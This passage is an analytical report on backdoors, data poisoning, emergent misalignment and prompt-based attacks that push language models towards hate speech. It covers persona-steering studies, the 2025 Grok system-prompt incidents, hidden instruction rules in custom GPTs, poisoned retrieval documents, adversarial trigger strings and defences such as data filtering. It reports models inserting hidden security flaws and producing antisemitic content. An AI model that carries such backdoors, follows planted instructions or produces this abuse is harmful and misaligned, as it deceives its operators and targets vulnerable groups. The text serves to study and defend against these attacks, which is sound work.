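The team introduced the term inductive backdoor for a backdoor whose trigger or behaviour never appears in training, so that the model has to infer it. In the version with the special format, the training data contained the trigger but not the political views. In another experiment, the data contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The researchers trained a model on the kindly goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film.

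A prankster could do the same to the library chatbot by adding answers to its training data in which it says that its favourite drink is rum, that it keeps a parrot and that it spent many years at sea. None of these answers contains pirate slang, and a librarian checking them would find them odd but harmless. If the chatbot then started to talk like a pirate, it would be using what it had learned in pretraining about how pirates talk.

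*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) provides evidence that a model can respond to triggers it has never encountered. The researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the context suggested that other AI agents were at work, then tested them on five kinds of clue left out of the training data. A model trained on a wide range of other clues inserted flaws in 97.6% of cases by one measure and 66% by another, while a model trained on a narrow range reached 18.5%. The wider dataset was also larger, which may explain part of the difference. The study tested for insecure code rather than hate speech.

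### Slurs that were not in the poison

Abbas and colleagues, who used African American Vernacular English as a trigger, gave their models prompts designed to bring out racist replies. The clean models refused every time, while the poisoned ones used racial slurs, often on the first attempt, even though those slurs did not appear in the poisoned data. The researchers conclude that the poison had weakened the models' safeguards and released prejudices learned in pretraining.

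That explanation is plausible, since pretraining text contains many slurs, but the measurement is poor. Abbas and colleagues do not report how many prompts they tried, how many replies contained slurs, or whether prompts in standard English worked equally well. They mention that prompts with the word "Black" often met less resistance, so the wording of the question may have mattered more than the dialect.

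It is also unclear whether the clean models had gone through the same fine-tuning on ordinary examples. This matters because fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's safeguards. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which such fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%.

The poisoned data also contained hate. Abbas and colleagues write in their conclusion that it lacked "explicit toxic content", but their method paired every prompt with a toxic reply that expressed a racial stereotype. They found that models trained on these stereotypes produced slurs when someone asked for racist material. Models that become malicious after training on insecure code have generalised much further from their data.

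### Why a narrow lesson might change the whole character

According to the leading explanation, a model learns to imitate many different characters, or personas, during pretraining because it has to predict text by many different people. These personas range from patient teachers to film villains. Later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. Fine-tuning on insecure code may then make a malicious persona more likely, and the model can already imitate that persona on other subjects.

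A formula from probability theory expresses the argument. Let *k* be a persona and d₁, d₂ and so on the training examples. Then

p(k | examples) ∝ p(k) × p(d₁ | k) × p(d₂ | k) × …

Here p(k) is the probability of the persona before fine-tuning, and p(d₁ | k) is the probability that this persona would produce the first example. Training makes the model better at predicting the examples, which favours personas that would have produced them, although it does not literally carry out this calculation.

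An honest assistant rarely hides flaws in code, so thousands of examples of hidden flaws make that persona very improbable. An assistant that is malicious in general and one that is malicious about code but kind about everything else fit the examples equally well. Evans argues that the second would be a very strange character and that pretraining text hardly contains anyone like it. If the generally malicious persona was 1,000 times as probable as the second at the start, that ratio stays the same however many examples the model sees. The formula also fits the control experiment in which the flawed code is requested for a security class, because a good teacher would write such code for students who asked for it.

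Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers used a second program, a sparse autoencoder, to break these activations down into about 2.1 million features, each a direction that tends to be active for a certain kind of text. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad data. They then altered the activations *a* directly, a method called steering:

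new activations = a + s × v

Here *v* is the direction of the feature and *s* the strength of the change. A positive *s* strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.

Ten features had the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", was most active on pretraining text in which morally dubious characters speak abusively. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from the aligned ones. In another experiment, the team rewarded reasoning models for giving wrong answers. Some of these models then mentioned a "bad boy persona" in the intermediate steps they write before answering.

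The evidence that such features affect misalignment is strong, because the researchers changed the features and observed the result. The evidence about hate speech is weaker. Steering with the "toxic persona" mainly made the model recommend breaking the law, in the style of a comically evil character, and several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction.

Runjin Chen and colleagues reached a similar result by another method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study from Anthropic's research programme. They compared a model's activations when it showed a trait, such as malice or flattery, with its activations when it did not:

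persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Changes in personality after fine-tuning correlated strongly with shifts along these vectors. The researchers could also reduce unwanted changes by steering the model towards the bad trait during training, apparently because its weights then no longer had to change to fit the data. This agrees well with OpenAI's findings. However, *Persona Vectors* and the insecure-code study are not fully independent, because Evans worked on both.

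### Later tests and rival explanations

Studies from 2026 support the claim that the relevant features come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found these features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they found stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

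The spread of a persona also follows a regular pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often a persona appeared on the subject of the fine-tuning and on other subjects. The two rates often followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on other subjects) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, and *a* and *b* are constants. One persona behind both rates would explain such a relationship. But the slope *b* was steeper for unsafe personas when the researchers let only the model's earlier layers change, so the spread depends on the method of training as well as on the data.

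Pretraining a model on text that describes AI favourably does not seem to protect it from harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose pretraining data differed in what it said about AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three bad datasets, including the models that had behaved best before. This is evidence against the idea that models merely copy stories about evil machines. It is weaker evidence against the persona explanation as a whole, because the pretraining text still contained human villains.

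Schreiber and Goldstein favour a different explanation, overtraining. They saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 but was still no more misaligned than the version trained on secure code. If the model learned the task by adopting a malicious persona, one would expect misalignment to appear as it learned the task. However, the persona may be present before tests detect it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found increased activity in the "toxic persona" feature when only 5% of the training data was bad, although those models still scored 0% for misalignment.

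Other critics suspect flaws in the data and the measurements. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers removed this difference, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They consider the phenomenon much more brittle than earlier work implied.

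Misalignment can also appear after training on data that isn't obviously harmful. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a 2026 critique, reports 5.88% misaligned answers after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on crude toilet humour, similar to the 4.01% that another team found after training on insecure code. But these percentages exclude incoherent answers, which made up nearly a quarter of the answers from the model trained on aesthetic preferences. Some of the answers that the judge classified as malicious may have come from a model too damaged to answer sensibly.

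The persona explanation therefore accounts well for the Hitler experiment and the steering results, but less well for the timing of misalignment and the small effects of arbitrary data. Anthropic is similarly cautious about its *persona selection model*, a general account of how assistants get their character. The company is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure how complete the explanation is and whether it will hold for models whose later training is much longer.

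### What an attacker would need

In nearly all of these experiments the researchers supplied the whole fine-tuning dataset, which an outsider usually can't do. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 1,500 of the health advice examples (25%) were wrong, and when 4,500 of the code examples (75%) were insecure. Both numbers are far above the 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor, though only the backdoor attack used a trigger.

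A trigger greatly reduces this problem for the attacker, as another experiment by Evans's team illustrates. They fine-tuned a model on mostly normal recipes, but put a harmful ingredient into those with fish or seafood. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when the researchers asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The good recipes had tied the misalignment to the sea rather than removing it, just as ordinary library questions tie pirate slang to "marmalade". Data about a religion's food or festivals might have a similar effect, though the researchers did not test this.

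The persona may affect how closely the behaviour stays tied to its trigger. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models under prompts that gave them characters such as a playful mentor or a competitor. In all nine tests, bad behaviour taught under a character spread more widely when the researchers had first made that character respond more like the default assistant. A backdoor would thus be better hidden if it used a persona unlike the assistant, with Hitler as an extreme example.

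Developers can often reverse the general effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on secure code for 35 steps cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and fine-tuning on good health advice cut it to 0.5%. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid misalignment altogether in five of seven cases by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of the skill they wanted to teach. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three common remedies left some misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts.

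Betley's team did not test realistic poisoning or defences in the December 2025 study. An outsider would have to get the 90 facts into a developer's dataset, where they would be mixed with ordinary examples, and the developer would then train the model further. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest a more practical route: a malicious customer uploads harmless-looking data to a company's fine-tuning service. This would produce a hostile model under the company's brand, but other customers would be at risk only if the attacker offered that model to the public.

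## Instructions and prompts that work without retraining

Someone who edits a chatbot's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) changes its next reply, while a malicious customer who uploads data to a fine-tuning service has to wait for the training to run. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI twice blamed altered instructions after its chatbot Grok posted racial propaganda or open antisemitism on the social network X. Ordinary users, who can't edit the instructions, have also obtained hateful replies by choosing their messages carefully, or simply by asking.

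### How one line reaches every user

With a system prompt *s* before the conversation *c*, the log-probability of a reply *r* is

log p(r | s, c) = Σₜ log p(rₜ | s, c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Because *s* appears in every term, one line added to it can affect every token of a reply. The service puts the same *s* before every conversation, so the line affects all users at once.

If the prankster gets the password to the library chatbot's settings, he can add a sentence telling it to use pirate slang, and it will answer the next visitor that way. He doesn't have to hold hundreds of conversations or outweigh anyone's honest examples. But a librarian would notice within minutes and could undo the damage by deleting the sentence.

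A model's earlier training limits what an instruction can make it do. Developers train assistants to follow the operator's instructions and also to avoid hate speech. An instruction to write in pirate slang doesn't conflict with this training, but an instruction to write hate speech does, and whether the model complies then depends on its weights.

*System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) treats an altered system prompt as a persistent attack, unlike a malicious message, which affects one user's conversation. It tested such attacks on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but used tasks such as identifying spam and comparing numbers. The best-known evidence about hate speech comes from Grok.

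### An unauthorised change in May 2025

X users can question Grok by tagging it in a post, and it often replies publicly, as Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On 14 May 2025, many of these replies were about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, although the users had asked about baseball, animals or taxes. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics, which Grok supplied before adding comments about white farmers.

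xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised. It admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised further checks and published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. xAI did not name the employee, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

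The explanation therefore depends on the company's word, but it fits the behaviour well. The subject appeared abruptly in answers to unrelated questions from many users, and stopped appearing after a few hours. A similar change had happened in February, when Grok was instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee had made that change thinking it would help, and the company reversed it.

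The South Africa posts were closer to propaganda than to hate speech. The reply that Czopek reproduces called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had rejected it. In mid-May, Grok also produced a post expressing scepticism about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, which Czopek classifies as Holocaust denial. It is uncertain whether the same edit caused this post. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified this, while US lawmakers later wrote to the company as if it had linked the two.

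### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that xAI now instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. xAI also added a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

On 8 July Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies. It associated Jewish surnames with hatred of white people, recommended Hitler as the man to deal with it, and wrote approvingly of measures from the Holocaust. Some of the Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI stopped the replies that evening.

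xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, gave three explanations in four days. The first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), announced that hate speech would be blocked before Grok could post it and mentioned updating the model. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Late on 11 July xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions.

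According to the apology, an update to the software around Grok went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and remained for 16 hours. It unexpectedly restored a set of instructions that xAI had retired. Engineers tested the instructions by ablation, which means removing parts of a system and observing what changes, and identified three lines as the main cause:

- Grok should be frank and not fear offending politically correct people
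- it should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply
- it should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging

None of these lines is an instruction to produce hate speech. xAI said they led Grok to prioritise an engaging reply over its core values and to reinforce leanings that users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. Grok therefore imitated extremist posts when it answered them. By this account, the July behaviour resembled a backdoor with a semantic trigger because hostile threads set it off, although nobody had planted it on purpose.

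The timing supports part of the account. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time was 6 p.m. Eastern time the next day, about when Grok began to disown its posts, according to Czopek. But some of the behaviour seems to have started earlier. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a thread from the preceding weekend in which Grok agreed with a claim that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and suggested that this shapes the industry's politics. NBC News found a reply from before that weekend's changes in which Grok had criticised such claims as antisemitic myths.

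The retired instructions can't have caused a post made before they were restored. The instructions published that weekend are a plausible cause, and so is an unannounced change to the model. A single thread is weak evidence for either, because Grok's replies to the same question vary.

### The prompt or the model

Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who once worked at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause of Grok's pro-Nazi posts than the system prompt. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he argued that a company wanting to prevent hate speech would train the model against it, or at least use a separate model to screen its replies. He compared relying on one line of a prompt to "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He also thought Musk's remark about compliant behaviour had some validity but did not explain all the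 posts.

Messing gave this interview before xAI apologized, so he was judging the published line about political incorrectness, which xAI had just deleted, and not the three lines the company later blamed. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, thought the prompt mattered more than Messing did. He told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

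Grok's training may also have contributed. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on, and many of the replies were false. According to an article carried by CBS News, nobody outside xAI knows whether it used them. The version in Dawn adds that xAI had instructed the people who rate Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Such ratings could make a model more likely to offend, but would not by themselves make it praise Hitler.

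The two explanations are compatible. In p(r | s, c), *s* is the system prompt, and training determines which replies are likely given that prompt. A model with robust training against hate speech might respond to an instruction to match a thread's tone by being blunt or sarcastic, but Grok's weights evidently allowed hate speech. If xAI described its ablation tests accurately, they show that the three lines contributed to the outbreak in Grok, but not that the same lines would have this effect on another model.

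*The New York Times* later tested how the system prompt influenced Grok by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that when asked which side of US politics had been more violent since 2016, Grok avoided an answer under the 16 May prompt and named the left under the 6 July prompt.

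By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok that was sold to businesses and didn't have these editorial instructions gave more neutral answers.

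If the weights were the same in all these tests, the prompts caused the differences. This is good evidence that a few lines in a prompt can shift a chatbot's politics, though not always in the intended direction. It is much weaker evidence about what caused the antisemitic posts, because a conservative answer isn't hate speech and survey questions lack the hostile threads that xAI described. xAI apparently did not regard the published line as the main danger, since on 15 July it restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

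Editing the prompt is also a limited remedy. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, often looked up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, although its instructions did not require this. xAI adjusted the prompt but also said it was preparing "a fix to the underlying model", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had expected xAI to make a superficial fix to the July problem and keep promoting Grok, Harwell (2025) reports in *xAI will "Stick a band aid" on Grok chatbot*.

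### Tampering and the operator's own mistakes

If xAI's statement is accurate, the May incident was tampering by an employee who had access to the prompt, evaded the review and changed the chatbot without permission. The July incident can be explained without an attacker, since xAI released the update itself and the retired instructions were apparently its own. Some users tried to provoke Grok, but xAI had supplied the instruction to mirror them.

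The two changes would look the same to a victim, but they call for different precautions. Reviewing every edit to the prompt would probably have stopped the May change. It might have missed the July one, which came through an update to other software and restored text that somebody may have approved long before. Testing the complete system in hostile threads before release would have been more likely to reveal the July problem.

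In a July 2025 letter, US lawmakers asked xAI what checks it had introduced after May, whether it had followed a different process before either update, and whether testing had revealed warning signs (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

### Hidden instructions in customised assistants

People outside AI companies can now write system prompts for assistants that others use. OpenAI lets customers build GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT, by describing in ordinary language what the assistant should do. Customers had made more than 3 million by early 2024. Users normally can't read a GPT's instructions, which protects the maker's work, but *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026), which studies attacks on programming assistants, warns that this can also conceal a backdoor.

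In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well such a backdoor works. Without changing any weights, they gave the model instructions for an ordinary task, such as sorting text messages into spam and legitimate ones, and added a rule that every input with a certain trigger should get a certain label. The trigger was a word, a grammatical structure or a topic. For topic triggers, they had the model identify the topic before choosing a label, so that it would apply the rule reliably.

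This meets the definition of a backdoor if h₀ stands for the same model with honest instructions. In the spam task, all six models gave the attacker's label every time a message contained the trigger word. The table shows how the hidden rule affected their accuracy on messages without the trigger when the attacker's label was "spam". The last column is from a different task, in which the model judged whether a text was positive or negative. It gives the percentage of inputs with the trigger that the model labelled positive, as the attacker wanted.

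| Model | Spam accuracy, honest instructions | Spam accuracy, hidden rule | Sentiment attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 94.2 |
| Mistral | 87.3 | 87.2 | 82.3 |
| Mixtral | 84.2 | 84.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3 | 94.3 | 83.5 | 99.8 |

Guessing between two labels would produce the attacker's label half the time, so the sentiment figures are less impressive than they look, but they are still far above chance. Stronger models were not protected from the attack. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the six on both tasks, and it always followed the hidden rule, probably because it is good at following instructions of any kind.

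Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves the assistant's usefulness. That overstates the result for Claude 3, whose accuracy on spam fell by almost 11 percentage points. A business would notice the drop if it compared the assistant with a version that hadn't been tampered with.

A grammatical trigger succeeded more than 98% of the time with GPT-3.5 on one set of news articles, and topic triggers succeeded nearly every time on a set of encyclopedia entries. A topic trigger would let an attacker select messages about a religion without poisoning any data or competing with clean examples.

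The study measured how models labelled text, not whether they wrote abuse. The most direct way to apply the attack to hate speech would be to give a moderation assistant a hidden rule to classify every comment on a certain topic as harmless, much like the backdoor that Wan and colleagues planted by poisoning fine-tuning data. Making an assistant write abuse would be harder, because the rule would conflict with the model's safety training. OpenAI also reviews GPTs for hateful content, though Zhang and colleagues question whether such reviews are enough. Analysing the intent of the text sentence by sentence and neutralising the customised instructions each made their attack less effective.

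### Text planted where a chatbot will find it

An outsider who can't write the instructions may still be able to write something the chatbot retrieves. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) divides this attack into two parts. The search software must select the planted document, and the document must then lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. Therefore

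P(attack works) = P(document retrieved) × P(reply follows it | document retrieved)

If the software finds the document for half of the relevant questions, and the model follows it in half of those cases, the attack works for a quarter of the questions. The document has to resemble the question closely enough for the software to find it and seem credible enough for the model to follow it.

*Phantom* (2024) turns a planted document into a backdoor. The attacker adds one document to the collection the model draws on and chooses an ordinary word or phrase as the trigger. The attack takes effect only when a user's question contains that trigger, whatever else the question is about. One goal is to make the model give biased opinions, such as hostile answers about a brand or a person. The attack could also target a religion, but it would still have to overcome the model's training against hate speech.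 It might be easier to make the model repeat a false accusation against the religion's followers as fact than to make it use a slur.

Retrieved text can have this effect even when nobody is attacking, as happened with Grok 4. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the model had no surname and searched the web when users asked for one. It found a viral meme about the July incident and answered with the Nazi-themed name that the earlier Grok had used for itself. xAI again changed the prompt to correct the problem. The incident shows that the mechanism works outside the laboratory, but not how often a deliberate attacker would succeed.

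### A nonsense string that worked on GPT-2

A user who controls only their own message can search for one that the model handles badly. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a short string that would make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce racist text whatever the user wrote after it.

Their program started with a meaningless string and repeatedly replaced its tokens to make a set of racist texts more probable. At first the team used racist tweets as the target and ordinary tweets to stand for users' messages. They later found that thirty racist statements they wrote themselves, without any users' messages, worked about as well. The search requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can use a published string without that access.

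The search produced a nonsensical string of six tokens for the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The researchers generated 100 texts with the string, read them, and judged 98% to be racial or offensive and 63% to be explicitly racist. Reading the texts measures hate speech more directly than the toxicity scores used in most later experiments.

One of the tokens names a racial group, so the team checked whether the name alone was responsible. Given only that word, GPT-2 produced 2 explicitly racist texts out of 100. When the team kept the rest of the string but substituted another group's name, the model still produced extreme abuse. The whole string apparently made the model write in a racist style, and the name mainly determined which group it attacked.

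The same string also worked on a version with 345 million parameters, which the search had not used. Its texts were more fluent, and 58% of them were explicitly racist. With samples of about 100, either percentage could easily be off by nine or ten points, so the small drop is weak evidence that size protects a model.

In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues attacked models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and could partly explain why such strings exist. When one sentence followed logically from the other, a single common word made one model classify the pair as a contradiction 99.43% of the time. Because of the way people had written the training examples, that word appeared mostly in contradictions, so the model had learned an accidental association that worked much like a planted one. This did not fully explain the triggers found in a question-answering task,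 and the team did not explain the GPT-2 string.

### Harmless questions that drew toxic answers

A nonsense string is easy to notice and block. After feeding forum posts to two public chatbots, Si and colleagues looked for ordinary sentences with a similar effect. Harmless-looking 4chan posts drew toxic replies in 5.21% of all exchanges with a small BlenderBot and 2.68% of all exchanges with a chatbot trained on Twitter data. These made up about 62% of BlenderBot's toxic replies and 38% of the other chatbot's.

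Posts from four communities on Reddit, a more mainstream forum, led to toxic replies much less often, at rates between 0.45% and 1.46%. The harmless-looking posts that led to toxic replies often concerned race, gender or politics, and many were questions. Some were general questions, such as what a person had meant by something. Si and colleagues suspect that an unfamiliar name in such a question leads the model to produce more or less random text, some of which is toxic.

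The researchers trained a language model, ToxicBuddy, to write such questions. It succeeded against the Twitter chatbot in 23.47% of exchanges, or 37.67% when they trained it on the groups of posts that had drawn the most toxic replies. Against the small BlenderBot, its success rate was 2.70%, lower than that of the original 4chan posts.

The team also sent ToxicBuddy's questions to three chatbots that were not used in its training. The table shows the percentage of replies that a safety classifier judged unsafe. For comparison, it includes replies to messages that people wrote to provoke chatbots and to messages from polite conversations.

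| Chatbot | ToxicBuddy | Written to provoke | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, medium | 2.90 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| BlenderBot, large | 5.80 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
| DialoGPT | 3.70 | 1.27 | 0.00 |

ToxicBuddy's questions were roughly two to three times as effective as the human provocations, but most of them failed. The results also depend on who or what judges the replies. Google's Perspective API, the team's main toxicity classifier, classified 8.27% of DialoGPT's exchanges as a harmless question followed by a toxic reply. That is more than twice the share of all DialoGPT's replies that the safety classifier marked as unsafe. A list of offensive words matched at most 0.1% of the replies in these three tests, so nearly all of the toxicity came from what the replies meant rather than from offensive words.

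A safety filter cut the attack's success rate to between 0.50% and 3.83%, depending on the chatbot, but made the chatbots much less useful. Two other defences stopped only part of the attack.

### Plain requests in 2026

Both experiments tested older models. GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, and the chatbots in Si's study predate the preference training that developers now use to make assistants decline hateful requests. The rates the experiments found are not reliable estimates for today's models, and the exact string and questions may well have no effect on them.

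The most recent evidence concerns a much simpler method, which is to ask the model directly. In March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments with no holds barred, and it produced racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism, according to a Sky News analysis by Harris (2026), *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. The users had not retrained the model, altered its instructions or searched for a special string.

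Grok also produced text that falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died. When people complained, it replied that this was not hate speech under UK law because football fans are not a protected group. The definition of hate speech supports that narrow point, since supporting a club is not a characteristic like race or religion. The same argument does not cover the posts about Muslims and Hindus, because those are religious groups.

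X deleted the posts Sky News had reported and opened an investigation, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's X probes 'racist, hate-filled' content generated by Grok AI chatbot*. The UK government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible", and members of parliament questioned an X executive about them two days after the weekend's reports began, as Carroll (2026) describes in *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

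Harris noticed that some requests for vulgar comments got no response, which may mean that xAI had begun to block certain wording. He gives no count of requests and replies, so there is no rate to compare with the 63% for GPT-2. The incident shows that a major commercial chatbot could still produce hate speech on request in 2026. It doesn't show that other assistants would have complied, since this chatbot's owner has promoted it as less restrained than its rivals.

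### Telling a found trigger from a planted one

The GPT-2 string is a found trigger, not a backdoor, because as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with the model. The model's high rate of racist text with the string is therefore h₀(x + t), the rate for an untampered model when the input includes the trigger. For a planted trigger, this rate has to be low.

Someone who only reads the outputs can't tell a planted trigger from a prompt that works without retraining. If a model gives explicitly racist replies 63% of the time with a certain string, ten replies will almost certainly reveal the problem, because the chance that none of them is racist is about 1 in 20,000. A thousand replies would measure the rate more precisely but wouldn't show where the behavior came from, because a planted trigger could produce the same words at the same rate.

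Tests that change one part of the system at a time are more informative. An investigator could send the suspicious message to the same model without the system prompt or any retrieved documents, then send the message alone to a version of the model from before the suspected tampering. In simple cases, the results would be as follows.

| Cause | Same model, no added text | Earlier model, no added text |
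|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction or planted document | Normal reply | Normal reply |
| Backdoor in the weights | Hateful reply | Normal reply |
| Found trigger | Hateful reply | Hateful reply |

The *New York Times* reporters did something similar to the first test when they compared the public Grok with the version without editorial instructions. Outsiders can rarely run the second test because companies seldom publish earlier versions of their models. Even when they do, an earlier version may already contain poison from pretraining.

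Testing a trigger string on a second model does not reliably show whether someone planted it. Wallace and colleagues' string worked on two sizes of GPT-2, but both had learned from the same collection of web text, so poison in that collection could have given them the same backdoor.

Even a clear result from the second test would not show whether someone planted the trigger deliberately. Further training can create accidental associations, as it did in the sentence-comparison models, and a trigger that appears only after fine-tuning may be one of them. Wallace and colleagues ask who is responsible when a model produces extreme text in response to a harmless-looking input. If the trigger was planted, whoever planted it is among those responsible, but proving that someone did requires evidence from the training data or from the people who handled it.

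## Detection in the training data and in the outputs

A developer can most easily find proof of a planted trigger before training, while they still have the poisoned examples. Training turns those examples into small changes spread over millions of weights, so afterwards the developer mostly has to judge the model by its replies. Before training, a developer can check where the data came from, remove duplicates and filter out toxic examples. Once the model is trained, they can test it, screen its replies and record changes to its instructions, though all six checks miss some attacks.

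### The origin of the data

In a provenance check, the developer establishes who supplied each piece of data and whether anyone has changed it since. When a dataset is a list of web addresses, its publisher can store a fingerprint of each page, which is a short code computed from the text. If an attacker later buys one of the domains and replaces its content, the new page won't match the fingerprint. Developers can't use this check to detect poison that was already on the page when the publisher made the list.

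Verifying the source of training data helps little when the source is what it appears to be. *Optimus* describes several such cases: an outside supplier poisons the conversations it provides, users post abuse on a forum that developers copy, or the forum was abusive all along and there is no attacker. A business that downloads a finished model has a similar problem. A digital signature can confirm that the file is the one the uploader published, but not what data the uploader trained the model on.

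A company that retrains its chatbot on users' conversations can record which account wrote each example and limit how many it accepts from one account. When Weeks and colleagues planted backdoors at an injection rate of 30%, about 7,200 of the 60,000 training replies were abusive. With a limit of 20 replies per account, their attacker would have needed at least 360 accounts. They did not test such a limit, and it would slow but not stop an attacker who can open accounts automatically.

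Removing duplicates works against attackers who reuse the same text. The language backdoor in *BadLingual* used the same insult in 5% of the training examples, so counting repeated replies would have revealed it. The random abusive tweets in one of Weeks and colleagues' attacks would also have stood out. At a 30% injection rate, about 18,000 replies were drawn from only 1,351 tweets, so each tweet appeared about 13 times on average.

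The backdoor that worked almost perfectly on BlenderBot would have been harder to find this way. Its abusive replies shared long phrases but were not all exact copies, so the developer would have to compare parts of sentences. That check would still miss abuse that is worded differently each time. Developers also can't delete everything that recurs, because ordinary conversations often repeat phrases such as "Thank you".

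### Filtering out toxic examples

A toxicity filter scores every training example and discards those above a chosen threshold. Weeks and colleagues tested two such filters, one built on their own classifier and one on Google's Perspective. They also tried filtering the chatbot's replies as well as its training data. Another defence kept the toxic examples but labelled every example "toxic" or "clean" during training, then always gave the finished chatbot the "clean" label.

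The table shows the percentage of toxic replies after attacks at a 30% injection rate. The trigger columns are for the backdoor attacks, with varied abuse for DD-BART and repetitive abuse for BlenderBot. The other two columns show replies to toxic inputs after the indiscriminate attack.

| Defence | DD-BART, trigger | BlenderBot, trigger | DD-BART, toxic input | BlenderBot, toxic input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
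| None | 89.62 | 99.50 | 60.52 | 40.06 |
| Data filter, own classifier | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5.86 | 2.22 |
| Data filter, Perspective | 0.72 | 0.04 | 10.86 | 10.80 |
| Data and reply filter | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.42 | 1.02 |
| Labels | 0.00 | 0.04 | 6.62 | 2.06 |

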